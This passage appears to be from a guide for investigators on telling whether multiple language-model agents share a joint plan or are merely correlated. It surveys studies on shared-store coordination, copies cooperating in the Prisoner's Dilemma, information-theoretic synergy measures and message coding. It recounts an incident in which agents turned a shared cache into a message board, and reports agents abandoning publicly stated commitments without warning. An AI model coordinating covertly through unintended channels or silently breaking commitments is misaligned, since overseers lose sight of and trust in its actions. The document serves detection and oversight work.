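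A task that requires agents to make different choices can be more revealing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds without messages, telling them only that their partners ran the same model. They rotated the labels of the actions, because two copies that both favour the first option would otherwise seem to coordinate. Most of the smaller open-weight models did fairly well in games that rewarded the same choice, but several came close to the worst possible result in games that rewarded different choices. The two frontier models did much better in those games.

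The investigator can run B many times without A's files and count how often it arrives at A's layout. In other runs, the investigator can give A a strange layout, such as one that stores every date as the number of days since 1 March 1900. If B's code fits that layout only when B can read A's files, common training is not enough to explain the fit, and B must be using information from A.

### Traces in a shared medium

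An agent can use another agent's information without any contact between them. In stigmergy, or coordination through traces, one agent's action leaves a mark on a shared medium, and the mark prompts another agent to act. Biologists first described it in termites building a nest. According to Heylighen's abstract in P2P Foundation's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism*, stigmergy needs no planning, communication "or even mutual awareness".

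Abrahamsson and colleagues, in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. An incident in July 2026, in which agents turned a shared software cache into a message board, motivated the study. Each run had four agents using the same model. The prompt described a store for intermediate results as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four used the same store. Two agents each held half of a calculation that neither could finish alone, and the other two had self-contained problems. At each step, an agent could list the names of the entries in the store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer.

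One run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went as follows:

1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. One agent of the pair had to add up the digits of 861298, and saved the result, 34, under the name C_B. Its partner did the same for 659838 and saved 39 as C_A. The task asked both for the product of C_A and C_B. The other two agents saved their results too.
3. The pair listed the store again, and each saw the name of the value it was missing.
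4. Each read the other's value.
5. Both checked the store once more and submitted 34 × 39 = 1326, the right answer.

The first agent saved its half because C_A "has not been supplied". Someone who saw only the sequence of entries might think two colleagues were exchanging results.

*Private stores.* In the main control, each agent got a store that only it could see, and the prompt was identical. Both members of the GPT-6 Astra pair found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store and in none with private stores. A second researcher, who had rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, saw a fall from 47 of 50 to 0. The agents therefore succeeded through the shared store.

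*The instruction to look again.* The prompt also told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. Every agent still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but almost none looked again after its partner had written something. The agents also wrote less often, with one of the pair saving a result in only 28 of 50 runs in one version and 23 of 50 in the other. The instruction had therefore produced most of what looked like teamwork. Since obeying an instruction can explain coordination even when the instruction doesn't mention it, investigators should test seemingly harmless sentences as well as explicit schedules.

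*Pre-filled entries.* In another set of runs, the experimenters put both halves of the calculation in the store before the agents started. All four models tested this way found and used them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose paired agents had written nothing in 100 ordinary runs, reached the right answer in all 50 runs of both versions. The agents needed a value under the right name, whether or not a partner had put it there.

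Some apparent exchanges were accidents. In the run described above, both agents with self-contained problems were working out the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second entry replaced the first. When the first agent read the entry back, it found 77 instead of its own 52, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. The log still counted this as one agent reading another's work.

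Such collisions made up most of the result for GPT-5 nano when the second researcher used new wording. In 17 of 50 runs, an agent read a value that another had written, although no agent had ever listed the store. In 61 of the 76 such reads, the reader had already used the name, often a generic one like "calc" or "temp". Excluding those 61 reads reduces the 17 runs to 2. No read by either member of a pair led to a joint success in any run. Shared training probably makes such accidents more likely, since copies of a model tend to choose the same names.

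Abrahamsson and colleagues do not infer that the agents intended to coordinate. With the instruction to look again, at least one of GPT-6 Astra's paired agents saved a result in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private. Without it, at least one did so in 28 and 23 runs with a shared store and in 27 and 20 with private ones. Similar rates were expected because the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had. The results show that the agents would save notes even when no other agent could read them, as an agent keeping notes for itself would, but not what they would do if they knew that someone else could read the notes.

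The reasoning traces support the same conclusion. Of 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry in the first version of the main experiment, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process in their traces, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing anyone else's entry, so the wording of the task probably suggested it.

The private-store control identifies the channel but doesn't show why the agents used it, because two agents with a real joint plan would also fail if they could no longer exchange results. Statistical measures of group structure have a similar limit, since one agent's answer depends on the other's whether or not they share an intention. A test of intention would have to vary what the writer knows about its readers. The investigator could truthfully tell A in some runs that B reads its file, and in others that nobody does. If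 A explains its layout only when B is reading, A is writing for B, though it might be doing so only to avoid errors in its own log.

### Correlated choice by copies

Copies of one model may have a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma besides team reasoning and altruism. With the earlier payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1.

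Suppose A knows that B is an exact copy with the same instructions. A can infer that B will reason the same way and reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 2 each. A therefore cooperates, and B does too, for the same reason. Each wants only its own payoff, and neither has promised anything or asked what would be best for the two of them.

The argument can also work for agents that are merely similar. Let *r* be the probability that B follows A if A decides to cooperate, and suppose B otherwise defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of

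3*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*.

If A defects, B defects too, and A gets 2. So A should cooperate if *r* is above 1/2. The threshold is higher if A thinks that a partner who doesn't match its choice will do the opposite, cooperating when A defects. A's expected payoff from defecting is then 2*r* + 4 × (1 − *r*) = 4 − 2*r*, and A should cooperate only if *r* is above 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory allows A to count its own choice as evidence about B's. Causal decision theory doesn't, because A's choice has no effect on B's, and it recommends that A defect even against a perfect copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that cooperation between twins in this game is never a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An investigator only needs to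 find out whether the agents reason this way, not whether the reasoning is sound.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a Prisoner's Dilemma and told them what percentage of the other agent's decision-making was similar to theirs. They also told the models that both agents were independently trying to maximize their own points. Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of cases, but never cooperated at higher similarity levels. GPT-4o, an old model, chose more or less at random.

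The models' reasoning traces rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. Individual gain was important in every model's reasoning, and arguments from similarity became more common as the stated similarity rose. The models also responded to the payoffs much as the calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what a player gains from the other's cooperation, the threshold in their formal model fell from 50 to 20 per cent. With larger gains from cooperation, three of the five models in this part of the study almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent.

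Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that these copies are not favouring their own kind, although they may seem to be. In their experiments with seven frontier models, a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy whose choices did. An investigator should therefore vary whether the agents' choices match separately from whether the agents are copies.

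Changing the stated similarity is a useful control, but models may respond to a similarity score even when it is uninformative. Kundu and colleagues also told models that the score came from comparing sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses, which are unrelated to how a partner decides. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as this score rose. Cooperation that rises with a similarity score may therefore be a response to the word "similar" rather than the result of reasoning about the partner. Adding runs with an uninformative score can separate these two explanations.

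Even if the investigator tells agents nothing about their partner, their choices may still be correlated. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, report that agents can infer that a partner is similar to them and settle into stable cooperation on that basis. The investigator may therefore also need to withhold the history of play.

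Correlated choice differs from similar training in that each agent takes account of the similarity. This helps explain why information about the partner mattered so little in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment and so much here. When two agents want to name the same city, the obvious city is a good choice with almost any partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's similarity to its partner can change which action it thinks is best.

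The most informative runs would be those where A and B have an agreement but are dissimilar. Suppose they agree to cooperate, and A then learns that B is a different model whose choices don't match its own. If A still cooperates, correlated choice can't be the reason, though A might just be polite towards anyone who proposes a deal. If A cooperates with a copy without any agreement but defects on a dissimilar partner despite having one, the agreement didn't affect A's choices.

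### Best replies without a commitment

Self-interested agents can settle into a stable pattern even if they are not alike. Suppose A and B each have to run a large job every day on the same machine. Both would rather run their jobs at night, but if they run them at the same time, neither job finishes.

| | B runs at night | B runs by day |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs at night** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A runs by day** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

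If A expects B to run by day with probability *p*, running at night is worth 3*p* to A and running by day is worth 2 × (1 − *p*), so night is better if *p* is above 2/5. If B expects A to run at night with probability *q*, running by day is worth 2*q* to B and running at night is worth 3 × (1 − *q*), so day is better if *q* is above 3/5.

Suppose that by chance A has run at night and B by day for two weeks. Each now expects the other to continue, so *p* and *q* are close to 1, and neither can gain by changing its time alone, even though B would prefer the opposite arrangement. The pattern can last for years with no conflicts in the logs. It depends on what each agent expects of the other, but neither has committed to keeping it. If A's data started arriving in the morning and made the night run useless, A could switch to the day without asking B. B would lose its run, but A would not have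 broken any agreement.

Even cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a best reply if the players expect to meet again. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then never cooperates again, and each round is followed by another with probability *d*. If A always cooperates, it expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*). If A defects, it gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that earlier language models were particularly good at repeated games of this self-interested kind, and less good at games that needed coordination. An investigator can check for this motive by truthfully telling the agents in some runs that they will play only once.

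Gold and Sugden extend their Hawk-Dove objection, arguing that the core of the standard analyses would count all such equilibrium behaviour as collectively intended. On their reading, Tuomela and Miller's account would include even mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Tuomela and Miller require people to intend to do their *parts*, and players in that game don't think of defecting as doing a part. The reply is fair, but it makes the result depend on how agents think of their actions, which the actions don't reveal. A could describe its night run as doing its part in an arrangement or as using the machine when it is free.

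Finding that A and B have adjusted their plans to each other, as well as their actions, is also weak evidence of a joint intention. *Intentions in Equilibrium* describes software agents that choose their intentions based on one another's and can reach a stable combination without any shared goal. A's plan to run every night this year may depend on B's plan to run by day, even though each agent's only goal is to get its own job done.

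The natural control is to replace B with a simple program. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses scripted opponents, including one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move. These opponents follow the same rules whichever model they face, so differences between models can't come from opponents changing their strategies.

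To test A, the investigator should tell it that a timer has replaced B, since A might otherwise treat the timer as a partner. If A keeps running at night, a partner isn't needed to explain its behaviour. The investigator can then change how often the timer runs B's job by day, and tell A the rate. At 50 per cent, night is worth 1.5 to A and day 1, so A should stay with night. At 30 per cent, night is worth 0.9 and day 1.4, so A should switch to day. An agent that switches near the threshold of 40 per cent is choosing best replies to the timer. A may still have had a joint intention with B, but this result shows that the earlier pattern was not evidence of one.

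### Choosing the controls

Several explanations can hold at once. In the shared-store experiment, the store, the instruction to look again and the names in the task all contributed. It is therefore best to change one feature at a time and then try combinations.

The investigator also has to check that the software isn't creating or hiding the effect. In one version of that experiment, the program rejected any reply with ordinary text before the command, which excluded all 50 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the same researcher used the original prompts with a more tolerant program, it excluded none, and agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs.

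| Explanation | Control | Result to expect if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training | Run each agent without access to the other | The choices match about as often as before |
| Similar training | Reward agents for choosing differently | Copies often duplicate each other, though stronger models may not |
| Obedience to an instruction | Remove one sentence of the prompt at a time | The fit disappears with a particular sentence |
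| Traces in a shared medium | Give each agent a private store | Joint success disappears, while agents write as often as before |
| Traces in a shared medium | Put the needed entry in the store beforehand | Agents use it as readily as a partner's entry |
| Accidental key collisions | Leave out reads of names that the reader has already used | Most of the apparent exchanges disappear |
| Correlated choice | Vary the similarity of the partner's choices, and include worthless scores | Cooperation follows real similarity and ignores worthless scores |
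| Best replies | Replace the partner with a timer, say so, and vary its behaviour | The agent keeps to the pattern while it pays, and switches near the calculated threshold |

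## Measuring whether a group is more than its members

Most of these controls require running the agents again, but after an incident an investigator may have only logs of what each agent did and when. Statistics from such logs can show whether the agents' actions depend on one another, and whether the group is predictable in ways that its members are not.

### Information that only the pair carries

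Suppose a nightly transfer works only if agents A and B use different ports, and each picks port 1 or 2 by tossing a coin.

| A's port | B's port | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails |
| 1 | 2 | works |
| 2 | 1 | works |
| 2 | 2 | fails |

Someone who knows only A's port, or only B's, still has to give the transfer an even chance of working, but knowing both ports is enough to know the result. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or.

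Mutual information puts a number on what one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) explains that in the exclusive-or pattern, each choice alone carries 0 bits about the result, and the two together carry 1 bit. Information that several sources carry only jointly is called synergy.

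A and B have no joint intention in this example. They toss coins, and neither needs to know that the other exists. The synergy comes entirely from the rule that determines when the transfer works.

Most cases are less pure. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe how to divide what two agents' actions reveal about an outcome into four parts:

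I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy.

Redundancy is information that either agent's action would provide by itself. The analyst can calculate only three quantities from the logs (what A's action reveals, what B's reveals and what the two reveal together), so they need another rule to calculate the four parts. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts.

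Synergy depends on the rule used to calculate it, so a score means little unless the analyst states the method. Suppose a job finishes only if A and B are both switched on, and each is on half the time at random. Together they carry 0.81 bits of information about the result, and each alone carries 0.31. Under the common rule, redundancy is 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.50. Riedl and Rosas apply another method to the same case, measuring how much one could disclose about the result without revealing anything about either agent's action, and get a synergy of only 0.31 bits.

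### Ten agents and a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages, didn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

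Agents that think alike do badly at this task. Riedl's (2026) summary of *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. The group can swing between the two indefinitely unless some agents guess higher than others. In preliminary runs, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, while making the model's answers more random raised them.

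The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts:

- The *plain* prompt told agents to help their group reach the number by guessing the midpoint of the range that was still possible.
- The *persona* prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to think through what others might guess, as a secondary approach.

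The third prompt also suggested that others might be playing roles such as guessing higher or lower, and told each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If agents then took up complementary roles, following that instruction would be enough to explain it.

### Three measures and two ways of shuffling

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and recorded whether the result was relatively low or high. The group's error was the sum of the guesses minus the target. Riedl then used three measures to look for structure from one round to the next.

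*Synergy in pairs* measures how much information two agents' current guesses give jointly, but not separately, about both agents' next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

*The whole against its parts.* This measure compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

score = I(error now; next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next error).

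Suppose the current error carries 0.6 bits about the next one, and each of the ten guesses carries 0.05 bits. The score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the whole predicts more than the parts added together. But if all ten agents move in step and each guess carries 0.6 bits, the score is 0.6 − 6 = −5.4. The formula has subtracted the same information ten times, so a negative score is inconclusive.

Riedl calculated how much information three agents' guesses together give about the next group error, a quantity called *I*₃. *G*₃ is *I*₃ minus the information given by the most informative pair among the three, so it is above zero only if the third agent adds information.

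Mutual information estimated from short records is positive even when the data are random, so each score needs a baseline. Riedl made baselines by shuffling the real guesses in two ways. The first swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but leaves no agent with a consistent role. If the real score is higher than the shuffled ones, it depended on which agent made which guess. The second leaves every guess with its agent but rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents' behaviour fits together over time. The main results use this second baseline.

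### What Riedl found

Overall success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The structure of the groups' behaviour did, though the measures disagree about how.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole against its parts, all groups together | above baseline | above baseline | above baseline, more weakly |
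| *I*₃ | about zero | about zero | clearly positive |
| *G*₃ | slightly positive | about zero | about zero |

Prompting agents to think about others thus made the group's next error easier to predict from its members' guesses, but the guesses of pairs of agents already contained nearly all of this information. Riedl attributes this to the agents all adjusting to the same group feedback, which made their behaviour stable but largely redundant. Agents given this prompt also differed from one another more consistently, either in how high they guessed or in how their guesses changed.

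Which prompts appear to produce synergy can depend on the baseline. In one check, Riedl recorded guesses at three levels instead of two. After a correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third prompt's groups did not. When the baseline was simulated agents that search mechanically and ignore each other, only the third prompt's groups showed synergy. Riedl reasonably considers the second baseline stricter, but because the results reverse with the baseline, they only weakly support any ranking of the prompts.

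The evidence also comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a significant score on the measure of the whole against its parts, which is less than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. An investigator with the log of a single incident has only one group, so they probably could not use this measure to draw a conclusion about it.

Synergy and redundancy in combination predicted success, but neither did alone. This fits the idea that members need to work toward the same goal while contributing different things, though it is a correlation within one task.

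Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt. Their success rates were:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest model, mostly swung between too high and too low, and showed much weaker signs of synergy than the larger models. Qwen3's agents instead reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for instance when 8 was too low and 9 too high, without concluding that the others' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

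All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Riedl and Rosas discuss the experiment again, but use the same data. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related idea by giving two copies of Qwen3.5 ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. Predicting the partner's choice raised success from 40.7 to 72.7 per cent when the agents had to choose different targets, but lowered it from 96.7 to 86.7 per cent when they had to choose the same one. Thinking about others seems to help agents make different choices, which Riedl's task rewards, but can hinder them when they need to make the same choice.

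Yuan and colleagues got better results with a prompt that told each agent to work out from the scene whether the targets required the agents to split up or converge, and then to take the part that fitted its label, such as Leader or Follower. Success rose to 99.3 per cent when the agents had to differ and 100 per cent when they had to match. The agents divided the work almost perfectly, although neither had made a commitment to the other.

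Riedl's groups are also doubtful cases of joint intention. Every agent had the group's goal, but only because the prompt assigned it. The agents had no open exchange that could create a commitment in Gilbert's sense, and little basis for relying on one another's plans, as Bratman requires. Team reasoning also gives them limited guidance, because many combinations of guesses add up to the target and none is uniquely best.

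### Collective effects without a collective aim

Systems much simpler than language models pass the same kind of test. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) applied the measure of the whole against its parts to ten simulated birds. Each bird followed three rules: fly towards the centre of the flock, keep away from the nearest neighbour, and line up with the neighbours' direction. When the birds avoided each other to a moderate degree, the flock's centre predicted its own movement better than the individual birds did. These birds don't intend to fly together, so passing the test doesn't show that a group has a joint intention.

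The most orderly flock failed the test, with a score below zero. With no avoidance, the birds circled regularly around a slow-moving centre, so each bird's position gave a lot of information about the centre's path, which lowered the score. A low score can therefore mean that a group is very tightly coordinated.

Interaction can even produce a result that the members did not initially favour. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and pursues only its own score, and the prompt doesn't mention the wider population. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history,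 then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes.

Populations usually settled on a single word. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference individual agents already had and sometimes created one. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of 100 in 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Interaction could also overturn a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more collectively preferred "gay".

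This is possible because an agent's first choice, made without any memories, can differ from the choice it makes when it remembers a mixture of past choices. In a small group, whichever word gets an early lead by luck tends to win. In a large group, luck averages out, and the result depends on how agents typically respond to their memories. The population reaches a consensus that no agent was trying to reach. An investigator who finds 1,000 agents using the same unexpected word therefore shouldn't conclude that they agreed on it, or that any of them initially preferred it.

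A group's behaviour may be predictable from one agent tested alone. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all using a small Mistral model, that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They also tested a single agent 200 times in each situation and recorded how often it shared. Drawing each decision at random with these frequencies closely reproduced how far posts spread in the full network, including the point at which a few early sharers set off a cascade.

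An investigator can use the same method as a control, measuring each agent's responses separately and simulating the group from them. If the simulation reproduces what the group did, a joint plan isn't needed to explain it. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the measurements may have missed a relevant factor. Baumann and Starnini found that an agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but shared it far more often when 20 of 100 had. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post were wrong, even though the agents had no joint plan.

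### What synergy says about A and B

A joint intention should often produce synergy, because partners committed to a result adjust to each other. If A falls behind and B takes over some of its work, one has to look at both agents to predict how the work will go. Finding synergy in their logs is therefore a reason to examine A and B together. But private adaptation can produce the same adjustments, and the coin-tossing agents produced synergy without adjusting at all. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in observed data doesn't establish its cause, and recommend randomizing a feature such as the prompt before drawing causal conclusions.

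These measures can miss a team that always succeeds. Suppose A and B agree to process 100 records an hour together, and B always does exactly what A leaves undone. The hourly total never varies, so there is no uncertainty about it, and neither agent's work can provide any information about it. The investigator would have to measure something else, such as how B's workload changes with A's. Riedl's experiment has a related limitation. Each run ended when the group hit the target, so the scores come almost entirely from rounds in which the group missed it.

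A committed team that does identical work may also score low. Suppose A and B agree that both will check every bill, so that a fault in one doesn't let an error through. If they always flag the same bills, A's flags reveal everything that B's do. All the information is redundant and the synergy is zero, even if each would warn the other before stopping and take over the other's checks if it failed.

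## Reading messages and written reasoning for agreement on a plan

Messages between agents may show them making a plan, which statistics about their actions can't show. But agents that only know about each other also send messages, and many of these sound cooperative. An investigator therefore needs rules for what counts as agreement, and should settle them before finding out how the work ended.

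### Coding the messages

Heeman and Hirst (1995), in *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, modelled how two people settle on a description of an object. One person presents a description. The other accepts it, rejects it or postpones the decision, and either may then change it, until both find it good enough. In one example, a speaker describes a figure as a man reading, and the listener answers "Okay, kind of standing up?" Heeman and Hirst treat this "okay" as tentative because the listener is still adding to the description. A program that searched a log for "okay" would wrongly count it as acceptance.

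Agreement on a plan needs a few more categories:

| Code | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of goals | The sender states its own task, needs or limits | A question about the other's task |
| Proposal | The sender says what each agent would do, in enough detail to act on | A forecast of what the sender will do anyway |
| Acceptance | The receiver says yes to the same plan | "Noted", or a yes with a new condition, which is a new proposal |
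| Confirmation of acceptance | The other agent shows that it has received the acceptance | A repeat of the proposal |
| Division of work | Both accept who does which part | One agent announces its own part |
| Revision | One agent proposes a change while the other can still respond, and the other accepts | An announcement after the other has acted |
| Release | Both agree that the plan is finished or cancelled, or one asks to leave and the other consents | One agent stops work |

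*Acceptance* is the hardest code to apply. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether two agents have agreed, and counts an agreement only if both explicitly consent to the same solution. Minor details can stay open. Under this rule, A and B could agree without choosing a copying tool, but they would have to settle the date on which the old database closes.

Two agents can also accept the same words and mean different things. In *Dialogue is the Plan*, İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) give the example of an agent that asks another to schedule a meeting for 2 PM. The other replies "Confirmed", but each has wrongly assumed they share a time zone. An acceptance that restates the plan in specific terms is therefore better evidence of agreement than a simple "yes".

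### Which lines establish agreement

Suppose the log of A and B contains these entries, here in summary:

| Entry | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | A reports that it is moving the customer database and expects to close the old one on Friday | Disclosure |
| 2 | B reports that it is rewriting the billing service and needs the old database until its tests pass | Disclosure |
| 3 | A offers to keep the old database open until Friday noon if B switches by Thursday evening | Proposal |
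| 4 | B says yes, provided that A leaves the table layout alone after Tuesday | New proposal |
| 5 | A accepts and restates all three terms | Acceptance, division of work |
| 6 | B replies that it has A's answer and will rely on it | Confirmation |
| 7 (Wednesday) | B asks to switch on Friday morning instead, and A agrees and moves the closing time to Friday evening | Revision |
| 8 (Friday) | B reports that it has switched, and both say that the old database can close | Release |

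The first two entries establish mutual awareness if each agent read the other's message. If the log ended there, A might still keep the old database open and B might still switch on Thursday, each for its own task. Entry 3 shows that A has a plan for both of them. B says yes in entry 4 but adds a condition, so the agents first agree when A accepts it in entry 5. From entry 6, A learns that B is no longer waiting for an answer. Further confirmations would add little.

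Entry 7 is the best evidence that the agreement still guides the work. B's request is less informative than A's reply, because B needs the extra time and could ask for it even without an agreement. A gains nothing from a later closing time, so its willingness to change it suggests that it wants B's part to succeed. A may also just be helpful, as many language models are towards anyone who asks.

### Messages that inform and messages that change behaviour

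A message can accurately describe its sender's plans without affecting anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes what its receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each could send a symbol before choosing an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both players could see them. The symbols carried information about the sender's next action, as if the players had learned to announce their moves. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the receiver saw it. The senders' original symbols still carried information about their actions, even though the receivers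 never saw them. In the smallest games, the mutual information between a sender's symbol and its own action was 0.198, compared with 0.202 in the ordinary version.

The signalling was a by-product of using the same network layers to produce both the symbol and the action. With separate networks for the two, the figure fell to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues also changed the symbols directly, which had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest. A language-model agent likewise uses one network for its messages and its actions. If A writes that it will close the database on Friday and then does so, this is evidence about A but not about whether B took any notice.

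To test for listening, the investigator can rerun B from just before it reads entry 3, keeping everything else the same but removing the message in some runs and changing the closing time in it to Thursday noon in others. If B switches earlier in the runs with the Thursday message, it is using the message. Changing the message is a better test than removing it because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a network may fail just because an empty channel is unfamiliar to it.

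The investigator should compare runs that start from the same situation. If A's message gives an earlier deadline, B might hurry when its tests are passing and object when they are failing. An average over both situations could then show no link between A's message and B's action, even though B responded every time. Lowe and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier measure of listening.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was in effect a large blocking test. Two agents each added a feature to their own copy of the same software, and a program then merged their work. The agents could message each other freely in one condition and not at all in the other. For the five models tested, all from 2025, messages made no significant difference to how often both features worked. But for four of the five, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages significantly reduced the number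 of clashing edits, which a test that measured only final success would have missed. These agents apparently took account of what a partner said about where it was editing, but this wasn't enough to make their designs fit.

An agent can act on another's message without agreeing to anything, just as a driver can brake at another car's turn signal. To isolate the effect of agreeing, the investigator can keep B's forecast the same and vary only whether B accepts A's plan. In some runs B writes that it expects to switch on Thursday evening, and in others that it accepts A's plan and will switch on Thursday evening. The investigator then gives A a reason to change the closing date. If A consults B only in the runs with an acceptance, A treated the acceptance as more than a forecast. If A behaves the same way in both, the word "accept" probably made no difference to it.

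### Plans that agents agree on and then abandon

*When Plans Collide*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws on Bratman's theory to divide joint planning into three stages. In *mutual responsiveness*, the agents learn what they need to know about each other to plan. In *joint plan formation*, they negotiate and commit to one plan rather than two parallel ones. In *subplan execution*, each follows that plan until the decision is final. Pairs of language models failed at every stage. They disclosed too little, stuck to proposals made without enough information, and abandoned plans they had agreed on in words.

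*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes such a game in full. Two agents buy from a common stock, for example 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has a budget and three private projects that turn certain combinations of materials into points. They exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, neither gets any points. A game lasts four rounds.

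The main experiment covered 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, playing copies of themselves and each other. Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' interests conflicted by dividing the highest possible joint score by the sum of what each could earn alone. At 1.0, both can have their best result. At 0.5, if each could earn 18 points alone, the most they can earn together is also 18. They also ran a smaller set of games without messages, in which each model played only copies of itself:

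| Compatibility of goals | Joint score as a share of the best possible, without messages | With messages | Rounds within supply, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The messages mattered a great deal, but the pairs still did worse than single agents. Yao and colleagues kept only the scenarios that every model had solved alone, with full information, at the first attempt, so the comparison is limited evidence about single agents. That selection does rule out difficulty as the reason the pairs did worse.

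A language model labelled a round as "agreement abandonment" if an agent publicly committed to a course of action and then did something materially different without warning. It applied this label to 17.1 per cent of all rounds and 41.7 per cent of those in which the agents asked for too much. The label covers more than broken agreements, because the partner didn't have to accept anything. Even a statement that an agent was "leaning toward" stone could count as a commitment.

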